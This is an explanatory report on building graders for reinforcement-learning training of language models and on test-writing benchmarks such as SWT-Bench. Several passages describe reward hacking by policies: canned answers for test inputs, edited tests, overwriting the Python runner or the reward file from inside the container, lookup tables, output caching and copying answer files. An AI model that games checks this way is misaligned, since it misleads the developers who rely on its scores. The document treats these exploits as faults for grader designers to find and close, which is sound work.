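# Test-writing and reward-writing benchmarks as evidence of skill at building graders for AI training

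## Graders, tests and reward functions: the background

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its attempts at a task and updating it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models rely on it in post-training, the phase that follows a model's initial training on predicting text. The grader is whatever assigns the scores. It can be a set of software tests, a checking script, a second language model that works through a list of criteria, or a mixture of these. Many papers call the grader a "verifier".

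Building graders takes money and attention. For an article in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at the startups that supply them with training tasks. Several said a single task, including its grader, costs $200 to $2,000, and one founder said that checking a grader against cheating takes "many many iterations". Language models that did this work well would remove a good part of the cost. Some existing research might show whether they can, though it studies tasks that are close to grader building but not quite the same. In the benchmark SWT-Bench, a model writes a test that reproduces a reported bug. In TestGenEval, another benchmark, it writes whole test suites. In Eureka, a language model writes the reward code used to train simulated robots.

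### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the policy. In each round, the policy receives a task, made up of a prompt and any files or tools that go with it, and makes several attempts. The grader scores every attempt. The training software then adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, to make the attempts that scored higher more likely.

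How a score becomes an adjustment depends on the algorithm. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others at the same task. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, give its central formula. An attempt with score r has the advantage

A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation + ε),

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group of attempts and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts and two of them pass, with a score of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Training pushes the policy towards the former and away from the latter. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every advantage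 is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. This is why several of the people whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that a policy solves at least 2 or 3% of the time.

The formula depends only on r, so, as Gupta and Joshi point out, GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes.

### One request, scored four ways

In a small programming job, for example, a function called parse_date turns text such as "2024-02-29" into a date, and a user reports that it throws an error on 29 February even in leap years. The policy has to fix the function and write a short explanation for the people who maintain the code.

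A unit test is a small program that runs one piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Here, the test might call parse_date on "2024-02-29" and check that it returns 29 February 2024. The test fails on the faulty function and passes on a repaired one.

This test alone is a weak grader, because a function that accepted 29 February in every year would pass it. A stronger grader runs five tests: 29 February must work in 2024 and in 2000, 29 February 2023 must raise an error, 1 March 2024 must still work, and a date in month 13 must still raise an error. The attempt scores 1 if all five pass and 0 otherwise.

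Unit tests can't measure how good the explanation is, so the grader also needs a rubric. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a judge, usually another language model, applies to an open-ended answer. It might give three points for naming the cause of the bug, two for stating which inputs now behave differently and one for brevity. A brief explanation that names the cause but leaves out the affected inputs would get four of the six points.

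The last way of scoring gives credit for partial progress. The grader could award 0.2 for each test passed instead of requiring all five. In reinforcement learning, a reward function is code that turns what a policy did into a number for training to increase, and adding intermediate rewards like these is called reward shaping. Here, the faulty function already passes three of the five tests (it handles 1 March and rightly refuses the other two dates), so a policy that changes nothing still scores 0.6.

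Real graders often combine several of these pieces. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, gives the example of a task to fix a login flaw, graded with two required tests, a rubric for code quality, automatic code analysis, a check of the security log and a check of which tools the model used. It adds that most coding evaluations use only unit tests and a rubric. The designer also has to decide whether every part must pass, a weighted total must reach a threshold, or some combination of the two applies.

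### Wrong verdicts and reward hacking

Suppose the policy repairs parse_date with the rule that every year divisible by four is a leap year. All five tests pass, but the function now accepts 29 February 1900, a date that never existed because 1900 was not a leap year. This is a false acceptance, in which the grader passes a wrong attempt. The opposite error is a false rejection, in which the grader fails a correct attempt. It would happen if the test for 2023 required an error message with the exact words "invalid date", which the request never mentioned, and a correct repair produced "day out of range" instead. Most papers, including *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), call these errors "false positives" and "false negatives".

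False rejections can distort results badly. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, an evaluation whose grader marked "96.12" as wrong because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after engineers corrected this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness (the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its steps). Anthropic does not report the effect of each change separately, so it is unknown how much of the increase came from fixing the grader.

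Grading errors shrink the difference in reward between correct and wrong attempts, which is what the policy learns from. If a grader passes 10% of wrong attempts and fails 20% of correct ones, a correct attempt earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1, so the gap falls from 1 to 0.7. Gupta and Joshi write this gap as J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ is the false acceptance rate and ρ⁻ is the false rejection rate. When J is 0, the score carries no information about correctness, and when J is negative, wrong attempts earn more on average than correct ones.

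The calculation assumes that errors are random. Many are not, and a policy can learn to produce whatever reliably triggers a false acceptance. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Egashira and colleagues planted flaws in a grader for arithmetic problems. After training with a clean grader, the policy solved 85.6% of problems on the first try. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", that figure fell to 0.6%. The policy did not learn to exploit a flaw that worked only half the time, because the trick did not yield enough reward for training to reinforce it.

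Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task. In the date example, the policy could write a function that recognises the five test inputs and returns canned answers, edit the test file, or copy the developers' own repair from a later version of the code. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) treats hacking as a special case of false acceptance that involves some active exploitation by the policy. Ordinary false acceptances arise from gaps in the tests. The Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's Qwen models, found that one of its policies retrieved existing solutions in about 4% of its attempts at software tasks. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts.

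The distinction matters to whoever has to repair the grader, but it doesn't affect the training update. The divisible-by-four rule and the canned answers both score 1, so both become more likely. The reward looks fine during training, so detecting a hack requires a measure from outside the training loop. OpenAI's *Graders*, the manual for a grading feature that the company is now retiring, recommends comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts, because a policy that has hacked the grader gets high scores from the grader and low scores from the experts.

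### Stating success and guiding the learner

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), crediting earlier work by Sorg, notes that a reward can define the task and can also lay "bread crumbs" that help a learner find a solution. Even in the date example, different graders suit these two purposes. Suppose parse_date has three versions: the untouched one, one that accepts 29 February in every year, and a correct one. The all-or-nothing grader scores them 0, 0 and 1, while the grader that gives credit for each test passed scores them 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The first set of scores is plainly the better measure of success, since neither faulty version should count as a repair. But a policy that never produces the correct version gets no signal from those scores, whereas the second set still separates a partial attempt from no attempt.

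Shaping carries its own danger, because added rewards can change which behaviour scores best. Say the reward function pays 0.2 every time a failing test starts to pass. A policy could then break and repair the same test over and over, and collect 0.2 on each round. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Give every state s of the task a value Φ(s), its potential, and for each move from s to a new state s′ pay

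F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. If the potential is the share of tests that pass, and one ignores discounting, repairing a test pays 0.2 and breaking it costs 0.2, so the loop earns nothing. With discounting, over an endless run, the added payments sum to the same constant for every policy that starts from the same state, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows. The ranking of policies therefore stays as it was. Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse: any other kind of addition may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows something more about the task.

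*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid robot learning to run, reports that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler reward shaping that lacks this guarantee. A robot will almost never learn to run by accident, so its designers add rewards for staying upright or moving forward and tune them by trial and error.

The same distinction applies to benchmarks. Those built on unit tests mostly test whether a model can define success. The model has to work out what correct behaviour is and write a pass-or-fail check for it in code, and usually nothing is trained on the result. Robot reward benchmarks mostly test whether a model can guide learning. The researchers typically supply the measure of success, and the language model writes a reward function that helps a robot meet it.

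A grader for language-model training may need both, though how much of each is debatable. Much of this training uses only a 0 or 1 at the end of an attempt, and developers keep the signal useful by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. OpenAI, however, recommends a score that rises gradually as answers improve.

### Proxies and predictive validity

A proxy is a measure used in place of something that is too difficult or too vague to measure directly. For example, passing five tests is a proxy for a date function being correct. The Qwen Team argues that every grader is a proxy for what its designer intended, and that training widens the gap between the two because the policy learns to exploit any difference. A benchmark score is also a proxy, so a model that scores high at writing tests for reported bugs may still write poor graders.

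In psychology, predictive validity is the extent to which a test score predicts performance on the task of interest. An employer might check it by seeing whether applicants who did well on an entrance test later do well in the job. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists predictive validity among several kinds of evidence that a language-model benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which examined 56 benchmarks, notes that few if any have been validated this way. It also found cases where benchmarks that shared a format, such as the same kind of score or task structure, correlated more strongly with one another than with benchmarks meant to measure the same ability.

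A correlation between test-writing scores and grader-building skill would not settle the matter, because larger and better-trained models tend to do better at everything. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, show how to allow for this. They ran 23 models on four commonsense reasoning benchmarks and on eight other tasks that should draw on the same ability. They then tested whether the commonsense scores improved predictions of the task results that already used each model's size and its results on unrelated tests. The scores consistently improved predictions for two tasks, one about characters who hold mistaken beliefs and one about whether events in a story are physically possible. For the other six, the gains were inconsistent or absent. Commonsense benchmarks are very different from software tests, but a test-writing score used as evidence of grader-building skill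 could also reflect general ability.

Do models that score well at writing tests or robot reward functions also build graders that can train another model to do the intended task? And do those graders still work when training rewards every way of passing them without doing the task?

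## What building a grader for language-model training involves, and how graders fail

Whether a benchmark predicts skill at building graders depends on what the work involves. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes it in unusual detail. The team, at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, needed science problems for reinforcement learning, so it wrote instructions that a coding agent follows in a loop without supervision. The agent finds a problem on a question-and-answer site or in a research paper, turns it into a task with a grader, tests the grader and logs what went wrong before starting the next one. Several people ran the loop in parallel and obtained 9,220 tasks. Language models therefore already do much of this work, but under rules that people wrote, some of them only after particular mistakes had ruined tasks.

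### Deciding what counts as success

A grader's author first decides which attempts should pass. In its guide, Anthropic suggests that two experts in the field, working separately, should reach the same verdict on any attempt. It also says the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. The date grader that required the words "invalid date" broke that rule.

Even in software, where success seems easy to define, passing the tests is only part of it. For *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, manually reviewed whether a project could merge an agent's code without substantial extra work. The reviewers looked for missing core functionality, inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting or typing problems, and code that was otherwise hard to read or maintain. Hidden unit tests mostly cover only core functionality. One researcher similarly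 told Barber and Denain that many solutions pass the unit tests but some make better engineering trade-offs, and that a grader has trouble telling which.

The author also has to define success both for cases where the model should do something and for cases where it shouldn't. When Anthropic built evaluations for web search, it needed questions that a model should look up and questions that it should answer from memory. A grader that covered only the first kind could produce a model that searches for almost everything.

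*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks, avoids part of the problem by using an existing definition of success. One task asks an agent to write an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The instructions come from Lua's published specification and the checks from its official test suite, so the two are unlikely to disagree. Engineers with at least five years' experience then compare each instruction with its grader. Reusing official specifications and tests works well for programming languages and network protocols, but it is of little help with a financial memo, which has no official test suite.

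### Writing the check

The check has to accept every valid solution, including those its author never thought of. Zeng and colleagues therefore test a program almost entirely through its external interface, such as its command line or the files it produces. The K2 Team's graders compare numbers by value instead of as text, and ignore the order of a list when order doesn't matter. Anthropic advises against checking that an agent followed a particular sequence of steps, because agents regularly find valid solutions that the designer didn't expect.

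A good check sometimes depends on noticing a property of the task. In *Introducing GBA Eval*, Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu (2026) ask a model to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. The console has no clock or other source of randomness, so the same button presses at the same moments always produce the same pictures. The authors recorded button presses from real games, and their grader feeds these to the model's emulator and to a trusted one, then compares the output frame by frame. This works for an emulator of any design. The authors' company, Mechanize, sells training environments to AI developers and offers this grader as a sample of careful work.

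The grader's author must also decide how to turn the check into a score. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, examined graders for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They work at Scale AI, which sells training data for such agents and so has a commercial interest in showing that existing graders are poor. In one of their examples, from the public benchmark OSWorld 2.0, the agent has to read emails, find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files. The grader compares the result with a reference file once and returns 0 or 1. On the public leaderboard, a leading model scored 0 on this task and two weaker models scored 1.

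Shi and colleagues call this a ranking inversion, but a single task can't show that the ranking is wrong. The leading model may have made a real mistake, and they don't say what it did. Their point about training is more convincing. An agent that gets dozens of steps right and one wrong scores zero, the same as an agent that never opens an email. If every attempt in a group fails because of a small mistake, the policy learns nothing. They found a related fault in a meeting-scheduling task, where a small difference in formatting or timing also earns zero.

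Partial credit restores some of that information. For tasks where an agent tries to improve a measurable quantity, the K2 Team uses the formula

R = (m − b) / (t − b),

where m is the agent's result, b is the result of the code it was given and t is a target. The formula applies when higher is better. When lower is better, as with running time, the team uses (b − m) / (b − t). Scores below 0 become 0 and scores above 1 become 1. If a program originally takes 10 seconds and the target is 4, an agent that brings it down to 7 seconds earns 0.5.

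### Trying the grader on right and wrong answers

Submitting the reference solution and confirming that it passes will catch plainly broken graders but few others. The K2 Team's agent therefore also submits empty, wrong, malformed, truncated and partly correct answers to each science task, and all of them must score 0.

Shi and colleagues measured how much a grader can miss without such trials. Coding models wrote 603 checking programs for office tasks, and all 603 gave full marks to the reference answers. The researchers then corrupted the most important number in each of 38 deliverables, an error that would make the document useless to a client. The graders failed none of them. In 25 cases the score stayed at 1.0. In the other 13, a check detected the wrong number, but the grader averaged that check with many others, so the total fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%. The researchers don't name the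 coding models, and the experiment covers only office documents, so the result may not hold for other models or work. It is still direct evidence that models can write graders that look sound but miss the most important error.

Averaging can hide a serious error, while all-or-nothing scoring gives a nearly correct answer the same zero as a completely wrong one. Suppose a financial memo is graded on 20 equally weighted items, one of which is the headline profit. A memo that gets only the profit wrong scores 0.95 under averaging. Shi and colleagues recommend a hard gate for the few essential facts, meaning a condition that sets the whole score to zero if it isn't met. Partial credit then distinguishes between the attempts that pass. The designer has to know which facts are essential, and too many gates would bring back the problem with all-or-nothing scoring.

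Testing a grader with wrong answers won't help if its author is mistaken about the right one. The K2 Team calls it a "concordant bug" when the reference solution and the grader derive the answer in the same wrong way. The reference solution then passes, but any correct solution from an agent fails. According to the team, these bugs were the leading cause of tasks that falsely appeared too hard, with no successes in four attempts.

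A task that really is hard can produce the same score. In one of the team's materials-science tasks, the agents had to convert a quantity from GPa⁻¹ (per gigapascal, a unit of pressure) to TPa⁻¹ (per terapascal). All four divided by 1,000 when they should have multiplied, so the grader correctly failed them. A terapascal is 1,000 gigapascals. If a material's volume shrinks by a fraction of 0.006 per gigapascal, the same property is 6 per terapascal, but the agents' method gives 0.000006.

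Suppose instead that the task's author had made this slip in both the reference solution and the grader. The reference solution would give 0.000006, the grader would accept only that value, and four agents that correctly answered 6 would all fail, for a score that is again zero out of four. Worse, an agent that repeated the author's mistake would pass, and training would reinforce the mistake.

The K2 Team finds out which has happened by putting the expected answer back into the original problem. One gigapascal is 0.001 terapascals, so an answer of 6 gives 6 × 0.001 = 0.006, the value stated in the problem. The wrong answer, 0.000006, gives 0.000000006, which doesn't match. The team also doesn't let the reference solution and the grader share any code that derives the answer, and has a second model review each finished task without seeing the first model's work. These precautions matter most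 when a single model writes everything, because it may well misread the problem the same way twice.

### Looking for ways to pass without doing the task

Besides wrong answers from genuine attempts, the grader's author has to consider how an agent could score well without attempting the task. The K2 Team's agent checks whether the expected answer is visible or reachable from where the policy works, and whether the policy can edit the tests or the file that holds the reward.

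The largest group of exploits the team found came from the policy's access to the grader's environment rather than from the checks themselves, so better test cases would not have helped. The policy ran with full administrator rights in the same container (an isolated software environment) where the grader ran afterwards. It could replace the program that runs Python code, write its own reward in advance, or leave behind a process that changed the reward after grading. The team removed the policy's administrator rights and made the grader stop leftover processes and seal the reward folder. Later audits found no more exploits of this kind.

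Other exploits did come from the checks. Some graders tested only a fixed sample of cases, so a lookup table with 25 entries was enough for full marks. Zeng and colleagues found a similar weakness in a task about speeding up a cryptography library. One attack stored earlier outputs and returned them whenever an input repeated, which made one function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. Their grader now changes the inputs on every timed call.

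Shi and colleagues add that a weak grader and a cheating agent should be treated as separate problems. On a task that called for two financial risk reports, an agent skipped the analysis, opened the file with the expected answers and copied them word for word, so the result looked perfect. A grader that mainly compares the submission with an answer file is vulnerable to this, and should instead recompute the results from what the agent submitted. Determining whether a particular agent cheated requires checking its transcript, the full record of what it did.

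### Running it at scale

Barber and Denain's interviewees said resistance to reward hacking was the most important mark of quality, and it remained their top priority even though models had become less prone to hacking over the previous year. They found it hardest to maintain quality while producing many tasks. One founder said that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher worried about how to tell whether contractors were secretly having language models do the work. Another complained that people build many careless, buggy copies of websites as training environments, and that these are useless for training.

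These are informal accounts from anonymous sources. Nine people gave spoken interviews and nine replied by text or email. Those who sell environments have a reason to stress that good ones are scarce, but researchers who buy or use environments raised the same complaints.

The interviewees also described work that is more about choosing tasks than writing checks. If no attempt succeeds, someone has to find out whether the task is possible, for instance by asking a person to solve it without seeing the answer. Once the policy passes about 70% of the time, a developer might replace the task with a harder one. One founder thought that subject knowledge and prompting skill matter more for creating tasks than machine-learning expertise does.

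Opinions differ on how much care to put into each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that on a fixed budget, making more tasks means making worse ones, which teach the policy less. They too write for Mechanize, which sells carefully made tasks. Barber and Denain cite the company's estimate that training uses about $2,400 of computing on each task, more than most tasks cost to buy. If so, a cheap grader could waste more money than it saves. The K2 Team instead automated production. Agents working on the same source in parallel converged on the same few kinds of problem, so the team had to assign each agent a separate subfield.

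### Inspecting the grader when scores look odd

A task that no model can solve may be hard or broken. Anthropic writes that when a capable model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. The K2 Team looks for patterns across attempts. If every attempt misreads the same clause, the instruction is probably ambiguous. If every attempt gives the same "wrong" answer, the grader may be wrong.

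High scores need the same attention. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Buleandra, an Anthropic engineer, was about to report a large improvement in a new model when he read the transcripts. He found that the model had started adding a limit to its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Much of the improvement disappeared once he fixed the harness.

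The best-documented inspections concern SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which a model fixes a reported problem in open-source Python code. The tests that accompanied the developers' own fix are the grader. OpenAI created the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three experts had reviewed each one for unfair tests and vague descriptions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an overview of the benchmark, reports that 93 developers took part in the review and gives Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5 to 10% of the remaining tasks had errors.

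By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that followed. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved over 64 runs. Of these, 82 (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or the description.

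In 49 of them, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. The tests for one problem in pylint, a code-checking tool, import a function named get_annotation. The description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another name crashes before the tests begin. In another 26, the tests checked for functionality that the description left out. The description of one problem in SymPy, a mathematics library, covers a single fault in a function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three. The remaining seven problems had other flaws.

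The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it selected from those that o3 often failed. Tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so problems with such tests were more likely to be in the sample. If all the other problems were sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 in 500, or about 16%, which is still well above Epoch AI's estimate. The audit was also poorly suited to finding false acceptances, because models tend to pass tasks with lax tests, and the sample excluded tasks that o3 passed consistently.

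Faulty tests also rewarded memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the task description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark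 is broken. The true figure could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

This audit did look for tests that let incomplete fixes through. The engineers chose that as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the review led by AI agents put it at 4.1%, so the agents were less likely than the engineers to object to a lax test. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the full set, which found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That range is lower than OpenAI's figure but doesn't necessarily conflict with it, because a task with lax tests is broken but still solvable.

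Most of these tests were written by experienced programmers and served their original purpose well. According to OpenAI, the programmers meant to validate one specific change, not to define a standard that any solution could meet. A developer testing her own fix knows what her function is called, but a grader has to work whatever name a solution uses. This matters for benchmarks that treat test writing as a sign of grader-building skill, because a test can work well for one fix and still reject other correct ones.

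Both audits concern graders used for evaluation. The tests would have the same faults if they were used for training, and Yang and colleagues regard benchmarks and training environments as essentially interchangeable. But a model being trained can learn to exploit a gap in the tests that few models would find by chance during an evaluation.

### The component skills

The work divides into eight skills:

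1. Specification: deciding which attempts should pass, and writing a task description that states or clearly implies everything the grader checks.
2. Finding the right answer: working out the correct result or behaviour, and confirming it by a route independent of the reference solution.
3. Writing the check: producing code or a rubric that accepts every valid solution, whatever its form, and rejects invalid ones.
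4. Score design: choosing between pass-or-fail scoring, partial credit and hard gates, so that better attempts score higher and the policy has something to learn from.
5. Validation: running the grader on varied correct, wrong and partly correct attempts to estimate its false acceptances and false rejections.
6. Hardening: searching for ways to score without doing the task, in the checks and in the software around them, and closing them.
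7. Production at scale: making many varied tasks of suitable difficulty without letting the quality of their graders fall.
8. Diagnosis and repair: reading transcripts and score patterns to tell a broken grader from a weak or cheating policy, then fixing the grader without introducing new errors.

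## Tests that reproduce a reported bug: SWT-Bench and its successors

Test-writing benchmarks most directly exercise one of the eight skills, writing the check. In *SWT-Bench*, Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024) studied a common form of this work, in which a model has to write tests that reproduce a user-reported bug before anyone has fixed it.

### How the benchmark works

The tasks come from SWE-bench, the larger collection from which OpenAI selected SWE-bench Verified. Each task pairs a reported issue in an open-source Python project with the fix that the developers adopted. Mündler and colleagues give the model the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and the model submits tests instead of a repair. It doesn't see the developers' fix or their tests. The issue is typically a few hundred words long, and the average project has more than 1,500 files.

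The evaluation software runs the submitted tests on the faulty code, applies the developers' fix and runs them again. Each test has one of four outcomes:

| On the faulty code | After the fix | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The test reproduces the bug (a fail-to-pass test) |
| Fails | Fails | The test is broken, or demands something the fix doesn't provide |
| Passes | Passes | The test is valid but doesn't detect the bug |
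| Passes | Fails | The test accepts the faulty code and rejects the repaired code |

A submission succeeds if it contains at least one fail-to-pass test and none of its tests fail after the fix. In the date example, submitting only the test on "2024-02-29" would succeed. If the model also submitted the test that requires the words "invalid date", and the developers' fix worded the message differently, the whole submission would fail.

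Mündler and colleagues also measure change coverage, the share of the lines changed by the fix that the new tests run:

ΔC = (r + a) / (R + A)

R is the number of executable lines that the fix removes or alters in the old code, and A is the number that it adds or alters in the new code. r and a are how many of those lines run more often when the new tests are added to the project's existing ones. A line is executable if the existing tests or the developers' new tests run it, so documentation and configuration are excluded. If the fix to parse_date replaces one line with two, and the new test runs all three, then ΔC = (1 + 2) / (1 + 2), or 100%.

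A test with high coverage runs the right code but may not check what that code does. The projects' own test suites already ran about 70% of the lines in the code that needed fixing, yet almost none of their tests detected the bugs.

### Scores since 2024

The first results are now mainly of historical interest. When Mündler and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly for a test, it succeeded on 3.6% of the 276 issues in SWT-Bench Lite, a subset of the full benchmark's 1,983. The best system, SWE-agent+, reached 18.5%. It used GPT-4 in SWE-agent, a harness designed for fixing bugs, with new instructions to write tests and run them before submitting.

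*Issue2Test* (Nashid, Pradel and colleagues, 2025) added a check on why a test fails. The program runs each candidate test and asks the language model whether the failure matches the issue. If it doesn't, the model revises the test, for up to 20 rounds. With the small model GPT-4o mini, this produced a fail-to-pass test for 84 of the 276 issues (30.4%), compared with 53 (19.2%) for SWE-agent+. Both figures leave out SWT-Bench's second condition, that no test may fail after the fix.

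The model could also misjudge the failure. For one issue in the documentation tool Sphinx, it decided that the test was failing for the reason in the report, but the test still failed after the fix. This can happen when a test exercises the reported behaviour but checks for the wrong result.

By March 2026, Mistral AI's DevstralTestGen had scored 89.1% on the public SWT-Bench leaderboard. The leaderboard combines results on Lite and a second subset, Verified, so this score isn't directly comparable with the 18.5% from 2024.

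*MULTI-SWT-BENCH* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) compares current models in a more controlled way and extends the method to eight programming languages. The experiments used 340 of the benchmark's 1,963 tasks. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, 65.3%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 56.5%.

All the systems did better on Python than on the eight languages together. Opus 5 succeeded on 82.5% of the Python tasks but 52.5% of the C++ tasks. The C++ projects are the largest in the benchmark, which may explain some of the difference. Models have also probably seen more Python in training.

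Memory could also have affected the results, because the issues, fixes and developers' tests are public. Opus 5 and Astra had no web access in these runs, so they couldn't look up a fix, but they could have remembered details of one, as GPT-5.2 did in SWE-bench Verified. Mündler and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-4 by comparing its results on issues from before and after the end of its training data. They found no significant difference, though they had few recent issues to compare.

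### The effect of the harness

A score on these benchmarks belongs to a model and a harness together. Kusama and colleagues ran four models in two harnesses, MSWE-agent and MOpenHands, both of which other researchers had adapted for fixing bugs in several languages. They also ran some models in their developers' own products, Codex for OpenAI's models and Claude Code for Anthropic's. The success rates, in per cent, were:

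| Model | MSWE-agent | MOpenHands | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.0 | 47.4 | 43.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2 | 57.9 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.8 | 55.3 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.6 | 48.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 56.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 65.3 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 11.8% to 55.3% when the harness changed from MSWE-agent to MOpenHands. The model produced a test that failed on the faulty code in only 25.6% of tasks with MSWE-agent, compared with 83.8% with MOpenHands. Most attempts with MSWE-agent therefore ended before the quality of the test mattered. Kusama and colleagues suggest that MOpenHands helps because the model can run ordinary commands and revise its work based on the results, while MSWE-agent has a more rigid interface. They didn't test this explanation separately.

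The ranking also changes with the harness. GPT-5.6 Luna scores highest of the four models in MSWE-agent and lowest in MOpenHands. Opus 5 and Astra each ran only in their own developer's harness, so part of the gap of nearly nine points between them may be due to the harnesses.

Comparing models in one harness avoids some of this problem. An index from the makers of OpenHands, the software that MOpenHands is based on, does this and uses SWT-Bench for its testing category, according to a snapshot on Hugging Face. OpenHands reports a clear lead for Claude models in that category, but the order might differ in another harness.

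Earlier experiments suggest how much the harness contributes. Mündler and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 172 issues with different kinds of help. Without help, it succeeded on 8.1%. Showing it the developers' fix and the files that the fix changed raised this to 10.5%, as did showing it an incorrect fix. Telling it which test file to edit helped more, raising the rate to 15.1%.

Part of the score therefore reflects how well a system navigates a large, unfamiliar project and follows its testing conventions. Someone building a grader for a new training task often designs the surrounding software too, so needs these skills less. A low score in a poor harness is weak evidence that a model can't write a good check.

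### Tests that reject the accepted fix

A grader that catches a bug is of little use if it also fails correct repairs. Kusama and colleagues don't report a rate for this error, but their results make it possible to calculate one. Opus 5 produced at least one fail-to-pass test in 79.4% of tasks, or 270 of 340. It succeeded in 65.3%, or 222. In the remaining 48 tasks, its tests caught the bug but something still failed after the developers' fix:

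(270 − 222) / 270 ≈ 18%.

For Astra, the figures are 235 and 192, also about 18%. The rate ranges from 8% to 18% across all 12 combinations of model and harness. Opus 5 and Astra are near the top of that range, so the models that caught the most bugs were no better at accepting the correct fix.

Some of these failures occurred even though the new tests worked correctly. In one task from Catch2, a testing framework for C++, an agent wrote four tests that all failed on the faulty code and passed after the fix. But the project also has an older test that runs many tests together and compares their combined output with a saved copy. The new tests changed that output, so the older test failed and the submission counted as unsuccessful. A grader with the same four tests in a separate file would have accepted the fix. Kusama and colleagues don't report how many failures were of this kind, so 18%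 is an upper limit on the share in which the new tests themselves were too strict.

The calculation also leaves out submissions in which at least one test failed on the faulty code but none of the failing tests passed on the accepted fix. Opus 5 had 33 of these. Including them with the 48, 81 of the 303 submissions that failed on the faulty code (27%) also failed on the accepted fix. Some of these tests don't run, and others require something the issue never mentioned.

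In an example from Jackson Databind, a Java library that converts data into program objects, the issue reported a crash on a certain kind of object. An agent wrote a test that reused a helper function from the existing tests. The helper required an error message saying that the program had blocked the object for security reasons. After the fix, the program no longer crashed but gave an ordinary error message, so the test still failed. This is the same mistake as in the "invalid date" test, but it is easier to miss because the requirement was in the reused helper.

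Other failures come from unstated conditions in the issue. According to a report about Day.js, a JavaScript date library, the library should describe a particular date as "4 months ago". That is correct only if the current date is in August 2020, so a test has to set the date to that month. Otherwise, it would reject every correct fix today. One run of an agent set the date and succeeded, while others submitted an empty test file or no new test.

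Whether a test succeeds sometimes depends on how the developers chose to fix the issue. In a task from Express, a web framework, users wanted errors in asynchronous functions (functions that finish their work later) to reach the framework's error handler automatically. An agent wrote a test that would have succeeded, then rewrote it to satisfy the project's style rules. The new version used an ordinary function that returned a failed "promise", JavaScript's object for a result that arrives later. It failed because the developers' fix handles only functions formally marked as asynchronous. Kusama and colleagues classify this as a test that lost its intended behaviour, which is fair given the issue, but the test would have succeeded with a broader fix that handled any returned promise.

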